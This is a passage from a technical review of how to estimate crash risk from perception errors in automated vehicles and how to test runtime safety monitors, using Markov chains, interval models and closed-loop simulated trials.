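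| State | Probability of reaching it | Probability of a crash from it |
|---|---|---|
| Early look | 1 | 0.0131 |
| Fast, two looks left | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Fast, one look left | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Slow, four looks left | 0.7 | 0.0016 |
| Slow, three looks left | 0.14 | 0.008 |
| Slow, two looks left | 0.028 | 0.04 |
| Slow, one look left | 0.0056 | 0.2 |

The overall crash probability is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.0016, or about 0.013. A crash is 25 times as likely after an early miss as after an early detection, and 91% of crashes follow an early miss. This happens without fog, a strange object or a faulty tracker. The model draws every error independently, but the early miss still affects the crash probability because it changes how many chances the car gets later.

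Simpler calculations underestimate the risk. Using the car's average of 3.4 close looks gives 0.2 to the power of 3.4, or about 0.004, a third of the correct figure. Replaying recordings of a human driver who always slowed down would give four looks every time and a crash probability of 0.0016, an eighth of the correct figure.

In this chain, halving the close miss rate lowers the crash probability the most, to 0.0031, while halving the early miss rate lowers it to 0.0074. A more cautious controller that approached crossings slowly enough to get a third look after an early miss would lower it to 0.0035, with no change to the network.

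### Building a chain from classification error rates

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to build such a chain from a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, the share of test examples that the network assigns to each class.

The modelled car drives along a road of 65 cells. A stretch of sidewalk beside cell 57 holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. The controller treats each label as true. It brakes for a pedestrian, slows to one cell per step for another object, and speeds up if the sidewalk seems empty. At each step, the car's speed can change by at most one cell per step.

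For every state and every possible label, the algorithm looks up the state to which the controller would move the car and adds the label's probability to that transition. Badithela and colleagues prove that the resulting chain gives the same probability of meeting a requirement as a direct calculation from the error rates. They compute these probabilities with the model checker Storm.

In one illustrative matrix, the network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. A car that starts at ten cells per step has to slow down at every step to stop in time, since 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells. The label "other object" also slows it, so each of the first nine steps succeeds with probability 12/15, while the last step needs the correct label. The probability of stopping is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09.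 (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

Cars that start slower generally do better. Badithela and colleagues explain that a fast car covers more distance per step, so it has fewer chances to recover from a wrong label. A car that starts at one cell per step would need several "empty" labels in a row to reach a dangerous speed.

They also varied the network's recall (the share of pedestrians it recognises) and its precision (the share of its reported pedestrians that are real). High recall with low precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none. Maximising only one of the two measures never satisfied all the requirements. Safety engineers often favour recall, and they can use a joint chain to estimate how many unnecessary stops that choice causes with a particular controller.

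For simplicity, the example assumes that the sidewalk does not change during the approach and that the error rates are the same at every distance, although real detectors usually do worse on distant objects. It also assumes that the matrix is exact, so the answer would look equally precise whether the matrix was estimated from 50 pictures or 50,000.

### Conservative models from limited data

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that should overestimate the crash probability rather than underestimate it. The method addresses two sources of error in earlier Markov chains: the estimated detection rates depend on which images were in the data, and the detection rate changes with distance within each distance band.

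One model that includes the car's control actions is an interval Markov decision process, which bounds each transition probability as an interval HMM does. One part of the model describes perception and another describes the car's control and motion. The second part lists the states that could come next without assigning them probabilities. The model checker PRISM combines the two parts and computes the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision over all transition probabilities within the bounds.

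The method builds the perception part in three steps.

1. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bands.
2. For each band, it counts how often the network detected the obstacle and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, a confidence interval that is never less reliable than its stated level. To be 95% confident in 20 bands together, it needs 99.75% confidence in each.
3. It fits a smooth curve of detection probability against distance to all the data, and widens each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the band.

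Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 900 of the 1,000 frames in one of 20 bands. The confidence interval is then about 0.87 to 0.93. If the fitted curve changes by 0.05 within the band, the final interval is about 0.82 to 0.98. Narrow bands have wider confidence intervals because they contain fewer frames, but wide bands need more widening in the third step.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on automatic emergency braking for a stationary obstacle. The controller chooses no, light or full braking, depending on the distance and speed. It has no memory, so it releases the brakes in any frame where the network misses the obstacle. To meet the safety requirement, the car must always stay more than five metres from the obstacle.

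The first test replaced the network with a formula that gave a detection probability of 50% at 35 metres and 95% at five metres, so the correct safety probability was known. The method's range contained this value at every band width. Without the third step, the range contained it only when the bands were very narrow.

The second test used the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The detection rates came from 500 drives towards the Prius at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 metres away, which gave 181,000 data points. In 500 further runs, the car started 50 metres from the Prius at 20 m/s with the braking system active. It crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the crash probability.

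| Perception model | Did its range contain the measured safety probability? |
|---|---|
| Full method | Yes, at every band width |
| Full method without the third step | Only for narrow bands |
| Single estimated rate per band | Never |
| Confidence interval of the fitted curve alone | Not for narrow bands |

This is good evidence that the intervals are necessary, but weaker evidence about a braking system intended for real roads, which would crash far less often. The bounds were already loose for wide bands, and small differences matter more when crashes are rare. If the true miss probability is 0.01 per look and the upper bound is 0.03, the bound on five misses in a row is 243 times the true value.

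The proof also requires the widening in the third step to be at least as large as the real change in detection probability within the band. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests and leave the theory for later work.

The confidence intervals also treat the frames as independent. Each five-metre band has about 4,300 of the 181,000 frames, but these come from only 500 approaches, which contribute eight or nine frames each. If all the frames from one approach in a band had the same outcome, the intervals would need to be about three times as wide.

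*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also builds an interval model from data, but each state pairs the car's true situation with its estimate of that situation. The next estimate can then depend on the current one, so the model can represent errors that persist from one frame to the next. This pairing increases the number of states, because each true situation appears once for every possible estimate.

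### How the risk of an error depends on the state

A miss at a busy junction is more dangerous than one on an empty motorway, even if the two are equally likely. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models this difference over a whole drive instead of a single approach. The model's eight main states combine three distinctions: whether the car is at an intersection or on the open road between intersections, whether it is travelling above or below 15 m/s, and whether it has to brake for a hazard.

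The four braking states are the hazardous ones. On entering one, the car either detects the hazard in time or overlooks it briefly and detects it late. Either path can lead to an accident, which ends the run. An accident counts as serious if the car was moving fast and minor if it was moving slowly. The chance of an accident within a given number of hours is found by computing how the probabilities change over time.

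Popov and colleagues estimated the transition rates between the eight states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. Other quantities, such as how often a late detection leads to an accident, may be impossible to measure accurately, so the researchers varied them to see how much the result changed.

In the first study, the car responded perfectly to every hazard it detected in time. Perception overlooked hazards with a probability of 10⁻³, either in all four braking states or in only one. When it could miss hazards in all four states, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 10⁻³, and the probability of a minor one was 1.2 × 10⁻³. Lowering the miss probability to 10⁻⁴ reduced both tenfold.

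When misses occurred in only one state, those at high speed were more harmful on the open road than at intersections, while those at low speed were more harmful at intersections. Popov and colleagues suggest that a developer should first improve perception for fast driving on the open road, then for fast driving at intersections.

The ranking probably depends partly on how often each situation arises. In the recordings, drivers went from fast, unbraked driving on the open road to braking there 2,870 times, but from fast, unbraked driving at an intersection to fast braking there only twice. The ranking might therefore change in a city with different traffic patterns, even if the car's perception stayed the same.

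In a second study, perception was perfect but the driving policy, which in this model includes the safety monitor, sometimes failed to handle a detected hazard. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 0.012, about twelve times that in the first study. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. The comparison between the studies is not clear-cut, because the first set a probability per hazard and the second set a rate over time.

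*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* assigns a risk to each possible error in each state. In an ordinary Markov decision process for driving, the choice at each step is a control action. Here the choice is the perception error ε. The controller g receives the false state s + ε, and the car moves accordingly:

T(s′ | s, ε) = T(s′ | s, g(s + ε))

The risk of an error is the future cost of making it now, with later errors drawn from an assumed distribution. Because that distribution may be wrong, the estimate can be made more cautious by averaging only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. The average can cover anything from all outcomes to only the worst possible sequence of errors.

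The risk depends on the direction of the estimation error as well as its size. The paper illustrates this with a pendulum balanced upright by a motor. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, the motor still pushes it back when the estimate is 0.4, but does nothing when the estimate is zero. The second error is riskier, although both are 0.2 radians.

Engineers can use this risk in training by penalising the network for risky errors as well as large ones, or by collecting more training images in states where an error would do the most harm. States where failure is already certain get little weight, because accurate perception would not prevent it. In the crossing example, a miss at the early look raises the crash probability by only about 0.04, but a miss at the last close look raises it from 0 to 1.

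On the pendulum, the risk penalty increased the mean time to failure from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500. For the aircraft detection system, the two techniques reduced the simulated collision risk by up to 37%. The paper has no comparable figure for cars, but the method needs only a model of the car's motion and a known controller.

### Stability when misdetection switches the controller

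For tasks with no natural endpoint, such as following another car for an hour, engineers can use the stability condition that Yan and colleagues derived with a continuous-time Markov chain. Their derivation treats the distance error as continuous instead of dividing it into bands.

The same analysis gives an upper bound on the long-run error and a lower bound on how quickly the error settles. Suppose again that the error shrinks at 0.5 per second while the car detects the vehicle ahead and grows at 0.2 per second during a miss, and that measurement noise disturbs the car only during detection. If misses take up 1% of the time and come in bursts that average one second, the long-run average squared error is about 1% higher than with perfect detection. If the bursts average 2.4 seconds and misses still take up 1% of the time, it is about 38% higher.

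The method for designing the controller can also include a target for accuracy. Before the car drives, engineers compute the design by solving a convex optimisation problem, a type that standard software solves reliably.

Their model is linear, so the correction is proportional to the error. They argue that this is not very restrictive, because other parts of the control system can compensate for nonlinear motion, or the linear model can plan a path for a more detailed controller to follow. However, a car that is already braking as hard as it can before a collision cannot brake twice as hard when the error doubles. A stability result is therefore more informative about following a vehicle at a steady distance than about an emergency stop.

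### What the state leaves out

A model checker needs a finite number of states, so engineers have to round distances and speeds. Suppose they divide the road into five-metre cells. At 50 km/h, the example car moves 1.4 metres per frame, so after one frame it may still be in the same cell or have entered the next. A conservative model has to allow both. In the worst case, the modelled car enters a new cell in every frame and crosses 50 metres in 10 frames instead of 36. The resulting risk estimate is conservative but may be too high to be useful.

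Finer cells reduce this problem but make the model larger. With 100 distances and 40 speeds, one road user gives 4,000 states, two give 16 million and three give 64 billion. Badithela and colleagues report that model checkers have analysed chains with billions of states. A busy junction would soon exceed that, and engineers would have to use simulation instead.

A more serious problem is that errors may depend on something the state does not record. Suppose a quarter of the pedestrians at the crossing wear dark clothes. The car misses them with probability 0.6 at the early look and 0.5 at each close look. For the others, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Averaged over all pedestrians, the miss rates are still 0.3 and 0.2, so the chain built from them still gives a crash probability of 0.013. The correct crash probability is 0.175 for pedestrians in dark clothes and 0.002 for the others,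 which averages to 0.045 over all pedestrians.

Intervals do not necessarily protect against this. If engineers allowed the early miss rate to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35 and the close miss rate from 0.15 to 0.25, the highest crash probability would be 0.024, still only about half the true value. The bound would hold if the chance of a miss stayed within its interval after every possible history. Here the chance can rise above its interval, because a pedestrian the car has already missed several times is probably wearing dark clothes, which makes the chance of another miss close to 0.5.

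Adding clothing to the state would correct the estimate, and so would adding any other lasting influence that engineers can name and measure. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, make the environment e, such as fog or rain, an explicit input to the perception function h:

next state = f(s, g(h(s, e)))

Here f describes the car's motion and g the controller. The environment stays the same throughout a run, so one foggy drive can produce the same error repeatedly. The system uses each observation to infer a set of situations that could have produced it, and acts on the riskiest one. It does not assign probabilities to the errors.

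In simulated cruise control, the corrected system stayed safe in 33 (73%) of 45 scenarios where the original system had behaved unsafely, and took on average only 2.8% longer to complete those 33 drives. The researchers think the remaining failures may have occurred because the inferred set did not always contain the true situation. The method also covers only the environmental factors that experts have listed.

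A joint chain has an advantage over a plain failure model when the controller changes, because engineers can keep the perception part, replace the control part and run the model checker again. But the perception part must cover the states that the new controller reaches. Cleaveland and colleagues measured detection at 6 m/s and applied the results to a car that started at 20 m/s. Their perception model depends only on distance, so it would not capture any effect of speed, such as motion blur in a real camera.

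The rates that Popov and colleagues used are similarly limited because they come from recordings of human drivers. A driverless car that keeps longer gaps than those drivers would brake less often, and the model's accidents occur during braking. Engineers would need new rates for such a car, which they could get only by driving it or simulating its behaviour in traffic.

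## Testing a safety monitor in the loop

In a closed-loop test, engineers run the driving function, the monitor and the brakes together and record how each trip ends, so they do not need miss rates from earlier drives. These tests require a simulator or a test track, and many published evaluations of monitors score single recorded frames instead.

### Frame scores and trip outcomes

A common frame-level score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among the remaining frames changes as the monitor rejects more of the suspicious ones. (Coverage here is the share of frames kept.)

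Neither score depends on the order of the frames, but the outcome of a trip does. Suppose engineers test two monitors on 100 trips of ten minutes. Each trip contains one hazard, which lasts for the five frames in which the example car can still brake. A single alarm triggers the brakes. Both monitors make the same number of frame errors, but one monitor's errors are scattered and the other's come in bursts.

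| | Scattered errors | Errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous frames missed | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Other frames with a false alarm | 1% | 1% |
| Where the misses fall | one frame of every hazard | all five frames of 20 hazards |
| Hazards averted | 100 | 80 |
| Trips with an unnecessary stop | 100 | 10 |

The false alarms in the right-hand column come in ten one-minute bursts. Both monitors can have the same AUROC and risk-coverage curve, but one prevents every crash and disturbs every trip, while the other fails to prevent 20 crashes and leaves 90 trips undisturbed. Requiring several suspicious frames before raising an alarm would change both outcomes.

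*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) studied the trade-off between risk and retained pixels in three networks that label each pixel of a road image, for example as road or pedestrian. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a set of images taken mostly in German cities. The out-of-distribution detector measured how far the network's output for a pixel was from its typical outputs for that class, and rejected pixels beyond a threshold. AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 on new Cityscapes images and 0.54 to 0.73 on American and Israeli ones.

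As an illustration, they also required a risk of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels kept, where risk is one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Every network met this requirement on the new Cityscapes images, and none met it on the American, Israeli or Audi datasets. The network with the best overlap on Cityscapes was not the best on any other dataset. On several datasets, rejecting more pixels increased that network's risk, because the detector removed correct pixels before wrong ones. These are best-case results, since the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, which a car could not do while driving.

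A per-pixel trade-off also does not account for what the rejected pixels show. Rejecting half the image does little harm if that half is sky, but rejecting the patch that contains a pedestrian may cause a crash. Henriksson and colleagues point out that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, and that the car should then proceed with caution. How well this works depends on the fallback, which their test did not include.

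Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined monitors that read a network's internal signals to predict its failures. One of the networks was VAD, which plans a path directly from camera images. On recorded drives, they counted a frame as a failure if the planned path differed from the human driver's by more than two metres on average over three seconds. A monitor trained on VAD's internal signals reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path reached 0.924.

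These figures look good, but they are weak evidence about crashes, because a plan that brakes slightly earlier than the human did can count as a failure without being dangerous. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as passing within a metre of another road user, AUROC fell to about 0.70.

Under another definition, a plan failed if its final direction differed from the human's by more than 10 degrees, and AUROC reached 0.925. Such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. The route command alone scored 0.795. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor that braked based on this score would brake in many turns without being able to tell good plans from bad ones.

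When the monitor without internal signals rejected the riskiest fifth of frames, the failure rate among accepted frames fell from 31.4% to 17.1%. In a car, rejecting a fifth of frames would mean using a fallback for 12 minutes of every hour, and each use would change the frames that follow. Advani and colleagues call their VAD tests open-loop and treat measures such as clearance as proxies for closed-loop safety. Those proxies may be misleading. *LaWanle* (2026) cites earlier work in which open-loop and closed-loop scores ranked driving models differently on the same benchmark.

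Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argue that metrics such as calibration error, which compares a network's stated confidence with its accuracy, cannot directly support a safety claim. They suggest gathering evidence that the network's error rate on the inputs the detector accepts stays below a set limit. This frame-level test is closer to what a safety case needs, but an average over inputs still doesn't show whether the remaining errors come one at a time or in runs.

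### Replaying crashes with the monitor switched on

Terrosi and colleagues measured coverage by taking trips that had ended in a crash and replaying them with the monitor. The test had four steps.

1. The driving function drives a simulated trip without the monitor until it crashes or arrives. The simulator records the starting conditions and every action.
2. The simulator replays the same actions. The monitor now runs and logs its alarms, but cannot brake.
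3. From two seconds before the recorded crash, an alarm triggers emergency braking.
4. If the car avoids the collision, the run ends and counts as a successful intervention.

Coverage is the number of successful interventions divided by the number of recorded crashes. The two-second window allows for the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance. Any earlier alarm counts as false, even one raised 2.1 seconds before a crash it would have prevented.

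The researchers saved the driving function at five points in its training, called checkpoints. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, one for every combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. The default traffic level was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map. Each table cell gives the crashes per kilometre without the monitor, then with it, and the coverage in brackets.

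| Traffic | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.95 → 0.228 (0.76) | 0.50 → 0.120 (0.76) | 0.66 → 0.205 (0.69) | 0.54 → 0.151 (0.72) | 0.29 → 0.125 (0.57) |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.95 → 0.257 (0.73) | 0.48 → 0.130 (0.73) | 0.68 → 0.204 (0.70) | 0.64 → 0.218 (0.66) | 0.32 → 0.147 (0.54) |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.96 → 0.278 (0.71) | 0.69 → 0.173 (0.75) | 0.76 → 0.220 (0.71) | 0.79 → 0.213 (0.73) | 0.51 → 0.204 (0.60) |
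| Twice both | 0.97 → 0.262 (0.73) | 0.74 → 0.192 (0.74) | 0.79 → 0.237 (0.70) | 0.80 → 0.240 (0.70) | 0.55 → 0.220 (0.60) |

Without the monitor, checkpoint 5 was the safest version at every level of traffic, with 26% to 42% fewer crashes than checkpoint 2, but with the monitor it crashed 4% to 18% more often than checkpoint 2 at every level. Engineers who applied the coverage measured on checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the measured 0.174.

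### Why a better driving function can be harder to monitor

The hazards changed between checkpoints while the monitor stayed the same. With twice the vehicles, checkpoint 2 created 0.69 hazards per kilometre, of which the monitor averted 0.52 and missed 0.17. Checkpoint 5 created 0.51, of which the monitor averted 0.31 and missed 0.20. The extra training greatly reduced the number of hazards that the monitor could avert but slightly increased the number it missed.

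Some loss of coverage is expected. Suppose a driving function first learns to stop for cars directly ahead, which a laser-based monitor also handles well. The remaining hazards are mostly harder, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Coverage falls, but the car is still safer, because removing hazards cannot increase the number the monitor misses. The crash rate with the monitor rises only if training also creates new, harder hazards, for example by teaching the car bolder manoeuvres. Engineers should therefore track the number of unaverted hazards per kilometre, since a fall in coverage alone may be harmless.

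The experiment gives strong evidence that coverage changed and weaker evidence that the car became less safe. Each cell of the table comes from 600 runs with at most one crash each. If nearly all the runs ended in a crash, the standard error of each coverage figure is about 0.02, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.57 is far too large to be chance. The 4% rise in crashes in default traffic could easily be chance, and even the 18% rise with twice the vehicles is less than two standard errors. Averaged over the four levels, the rise is about 13%, with a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the runs share 150 starting points and all five checkpoints come from one training history. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that such a reversal can happen, and say their simulated car is too immature to show how common it is.

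The replay may also make the monitor look safer than it is. The monitor can brake only in the last two seconds before a certain crash, and the run ends as soon as the car avoids that crash. The replay therefore excludes any crash the monitor might cause, for example by braking so suddenly that the car behind runs into it, so the monitor can't make any version of the driving function look less safe. This omission matters more for the later checkpoints, because the false-alarm fraction doubled from 0.004 to 0.008 between checkpoints 1 and 5 in the two levels with extra vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues left crashes caused by the monitor to future work.

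### A risk model for emergency braking

Some engineers try to estimate the value of a monitor without driving the car at all. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, built a risk model for a car that brakes if either an object detector sees an obstacle or an OOD detector finds the image unfamiliar. The model covers two failures: no braking when there is a hazard, and braking when there is none. They gave the first a severity of 3, because it can cause a head-on collision, and the second a severity of 1, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind:

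risk = 3 × P(missed hazard) + 1 × P(unnecessary braking)

Let m be the probability that a frame contains a hazard that the object detector misses, and s the probability that the OOD detector stays silent. If the two detectors are independent:

P(missed hazard) = m × s

Unnecessary braking needs only one of the detectors to raise an alarm when there is no hazard. Let u be the probability that the object detector does so, r the probability of an OOD alarm on any frame, and p the share of frames with a hazard. Then:

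P(unnecessary braking) = u + r(1 − p) − ur

The full model also includes the probability that a detector misses its deadline, because both networks share a small graphics processor. A larger input image makes a detector more accurate but slower, so improving one detector can make the other miss its deadline. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore searched for the image sizes and alarm thresholds that gave the lowest risk without using more computing time than the original system.

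At four images a second, the object detector alone had a risk of 0.634. Adding an OOD detector reduced the risk to 0.210, although the object detector had to use smaller images to meet the constraints. The paper reports a 42.3% reduction, which is the absolute difference between the two risks; the relative reduction is 67%. At five images a second, no combination met the constraints.

The formula for missed hazards assumes that the two detectors are independent, and rain makes that unlikely. Suppose half of the hazardous frames are rainy. The object detector misses 5% of hazards in dry weather and 60% in rain, while the OOD detector raises no alarm in 98% of dry frames and 10% of rainy ones. Overall, the object detector misses 32.5% of hazards and the OOD detector raises no alarm in 54% of frames, so the formula gives 17.6% missed hazards. The correct figure is 5.5%, because the OOD detector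 raises most of its alarms in rain, where the object detector misses most of its hazards.

The formula can also underestimate missed hazards. Suppose a tenth of hazardous frames come at dusk, which resembles the OOD detector's training data. The OOD detector stays silent in 98% of these frames, while the object detector misses half the hazards. The other frames are split equally between dry weather and rain, where the object detector now misses 5% of the hazards. The formula gives 5.5% for hazards missed while the OOD detector is silent, but the correct figure is 7.3%. Engineers can check the independence assumption by comparing how often the OOD detector was silent in labelled frames where the object detector missed a hazard with how often it was silent overall.

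The model also assumes that frames are independent over time. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that this assumption fails in practice, because earlier braking affects later images and the weather hardly changes between frames.

Their result for unnecessary braking shows why testing in the loop matters. They report that most of the remaining risk of 0.210 comes from unnecessary braking, so it happens in between 11% and 21% of frames. At four images a second, the car would get an unnecessary brake command every one to two and a half seconds on average. It would hardly move, and its images would soon be those of a standing car. The test images don't include this effect because they came from a simulated car on autopilot that did not respond to the detectors. However, eight of the ten rain levels in the dataset counted as unfamiliar, so an ordinary drive would have fewer alarms.

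### Would acting on the alarm have helped?

An alarm is useful only if the trip would have gone worse without it. This is hard to establish on the road because each episode of real driving has only one recorded outcome, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes. A simulator can run the same situation again with a different action. *BranchDrive* (2026) does this by keeping the route, scenario, random seed and decision point fixed while varying what the car does. The paired replay of Terrosi and colleagues is a simple form of this, with one alternative action and one moment to take it.

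In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) took counterfactual testing further with robot arms. They saved the full state of the simulator and the robot's control network at regular points in each attempt at a task. They then ran 128,340 restarts from these points, either letting the robot continue or running a scripted recovery in which it froze, let go of any object and backed away.

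In one of the main test sets, the robot failed 66 tasks. Only 14 of those failures included a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. Adding the recovery script as a second option raised the number to 34. For the other 32, no alarm, however early, could have saved the attempt with the available responses. In tests with a deliberately weakened control network, the recovery script did worse than continuing, so the right response also depended on the control network, the robot's counterpart to the driving function.

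Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated whether a monitor that stops and restarts a task is worth having. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures in which the monitor raises an alarm, c the cost of each time step, T the length of a failed attempt and t the time of the alarm. The monitor saves time overall only if its false-alarm rate stays below:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d · c · (T − t) / (cost of a false alarm)

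The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to a restart and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. In the same test set, 13.7% of attempts failed, and one monitor caught 88% of those failures, on average at step 133 of 220. A false alarm carried a penalty of 1.24, including the new attempt. The monitor could therefore save time only if its false-alarm rate was below about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at once would save time only with a false-alarm rate below 2.0% to 3.3%. The exact limit depends on the assumed penalties, but this monitor still lost time when the researchers set the penalty for a typical attempt anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 of that for a restart.

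Ordinary measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons across several monitors and test sets. But in all 15 comparisons of cost, using a monitor was no better than never intervening. One reason for the discrepancy is that every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score based only on the length of the attempt separated failures from successes perfectly. When the comparison covered only the early part of each attempt, one monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

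The robot's costs do not apply to cars, because a crash is far worse than a failed grasp, but the same comparison does. A monitor helps if it averts more crashes than its unnecessary stops cause, assuming the crashes are equally severe. For checkpoint 2 in default traffic, the monitor averted 0.38 crashes per kilometre. If the car averages 30 km/h and the monitor's false alarms come in bursts of ten steps, a false-alarm fraction of 0.007 gives 0.84 unnecessary stops per kilometre. The monitor then does more good than harm unless at least 45% of those stops cause a crash.

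If a mature driving function would crash only once in a million kilometres without the monitor, a monitor with the same coverage and false-alarm rate would avert 0.76 crashes over that distance and make 840,000 unnecessary stops. If more than about one in 1.1 million of those stops causes a crash, the car is safer without the monitor. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable in early testing may therefore make the monitor harmful once the driving function improves, even if the monitor's coverage never changes.

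### Closed-loop driving tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent driving studies let the alarm act on the car during the whole run. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attached a collision monitor to UniAD, a network that drives directly from camera images, and tested it in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages imminent collisions. The first alarm stopped the car and kept the brake on until the end of the run. Without the monitor, the car crashed in 63.9% of runs. Two versions of the monitor reduced this to 23.7% and 26.5%. The researchers scored each scene with a monitor that had not been trained on that scene.

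That is a large reduction, and unlike the paired replay, it accounts for any crash that braking causes during the run. But every run contains a staged danger and the car has no destination, so a rule that braked at the start of every run might also have scored well. The result needs a comparison with such a rule and a separate test on ordinary trips.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort braking monitor for both missed and unnecessary braking. It compared the monitor's decisions with what would have happened without braking, and excluded collisions that no braking could have avoided. When the vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When another road user crossed the car's path, the monitor commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable cases (76%). It also braked in 799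 of 71,497 crossings (1.1%) that would have ended safely.

A false-alarm rate of 1.1% sounds low because the test contained one avoidable collision for every two safe crossings. If only one crossing in 100,000 would end in a collision, the monitor would make about 1,500 unnecessary stops for each collision in which it correctly braked. The false-alarm rate for the vehicle ahead is much less certain because it comes from only 18 trials without a collision, in four of which the monitor braked.

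When collisions are rare, even a large closed-loop test may not show which of two systems is safer. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared ways of choosing which parts of an image a detector should examine. On 155 simulated routes, each driven three times, preventable collisions occurred in 2 of 465 runs with the proposed method and in 5 to 8 with the alternatives. If two methods were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 2 to 7 about 18% of the time. The paper therefore says that its experiment measures braking behaviour, not safety. Missed braking episodes, which it also counts, are a more useful measure for tests of this size.

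The definition of a preventable collision also affects the result. *Check Your Blind Spots* excludes side and rear impacts and any collision in which the need to brake arises too late. At 50 km/h, its cut-off is 2.7 seconds before contact, while Terrosi and colleagues use a two-second window. Changing the cut-off alone can raise or lower a monitor's coverage.

Closed-loop runs also reveal failures that occur after a monitor raises an alarm. *AutoAgent0* compared its own system with several standard monitors in a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. A monitor that checks for safe distances detected the danger and requested braking, but the car's software selected the original plan because it scored higher. The later braking did not prevent the collisions. A frame-level test would have counted that alarm as correct. A monitor based on the network's uncertainty never raised an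 alarm in the same encounter. These are single examples, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

The rules for ending a run can also distort results. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested monitored cars with an obstacle in their lane. The monitor braked as intended, but every car scored zero for route completion because the simulator ended each run when the car stopped fully. The paper attributes the zero scores to its test protocol. If the runs had continued, a car might have driven on safely once the obstacle was gone, or another vehicle might have hit it from behind.

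### A test procedure

The evidence above suggests five steps for testing a monitor before it goes on the road.

1. Sample whole trips. Each trip should run until the car arrives, crashes or reaches a time limit, and should continue after the monitor brakes. Trips need to be long enough to contain the conditions that cause bursts. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) gives every model the same routes and random seeds, which makes comparisons fair, but its episodes last only 6.7 seconds, too short for the example car to cross its bank of fog. If engineers include extra trips in rare conditions, they should weight the results by how often those conditions occur on the road.

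2. Split the data by trip, as when fitting a hidden-state model. Yuhas and Easwaran instead drew 300 training images and 100 validation images from each of the same 20 clips, which were 17 seconds long. A detector can do well on such a set by recognising the street. Trips through the same fog on the same road should also stay together. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues treated variants of the same task as a group, the uncertainty interval for one monitor's cost became more than twice as wide.

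3. Hold whole conditions out of training and tuning. Yuhas and Easwaran selected the part of their OOD detector that responded best to rain and then tested it on rain, which says little about glare or a strange object. *Fail2Drive* (2026) criticises closed-loop benchmarks that reuse the objects and scenarios from training, since a driving model may simply have memorised them. The alarm threshold needs the same treatment. In the robot study, researchers tuned one type of monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate, but its rate on new tasks averaged 26.5%.

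4. Run each trip with and without the monitor from the same starting state, with its brakes active throughout. Before comparing the runs, engineers should confirm that a replay without any change reproduces the original trip, as all 3,000 such checks did in the robot study. They can then count the crashes averted, the crashes caused and the unnecessary stops per trip.

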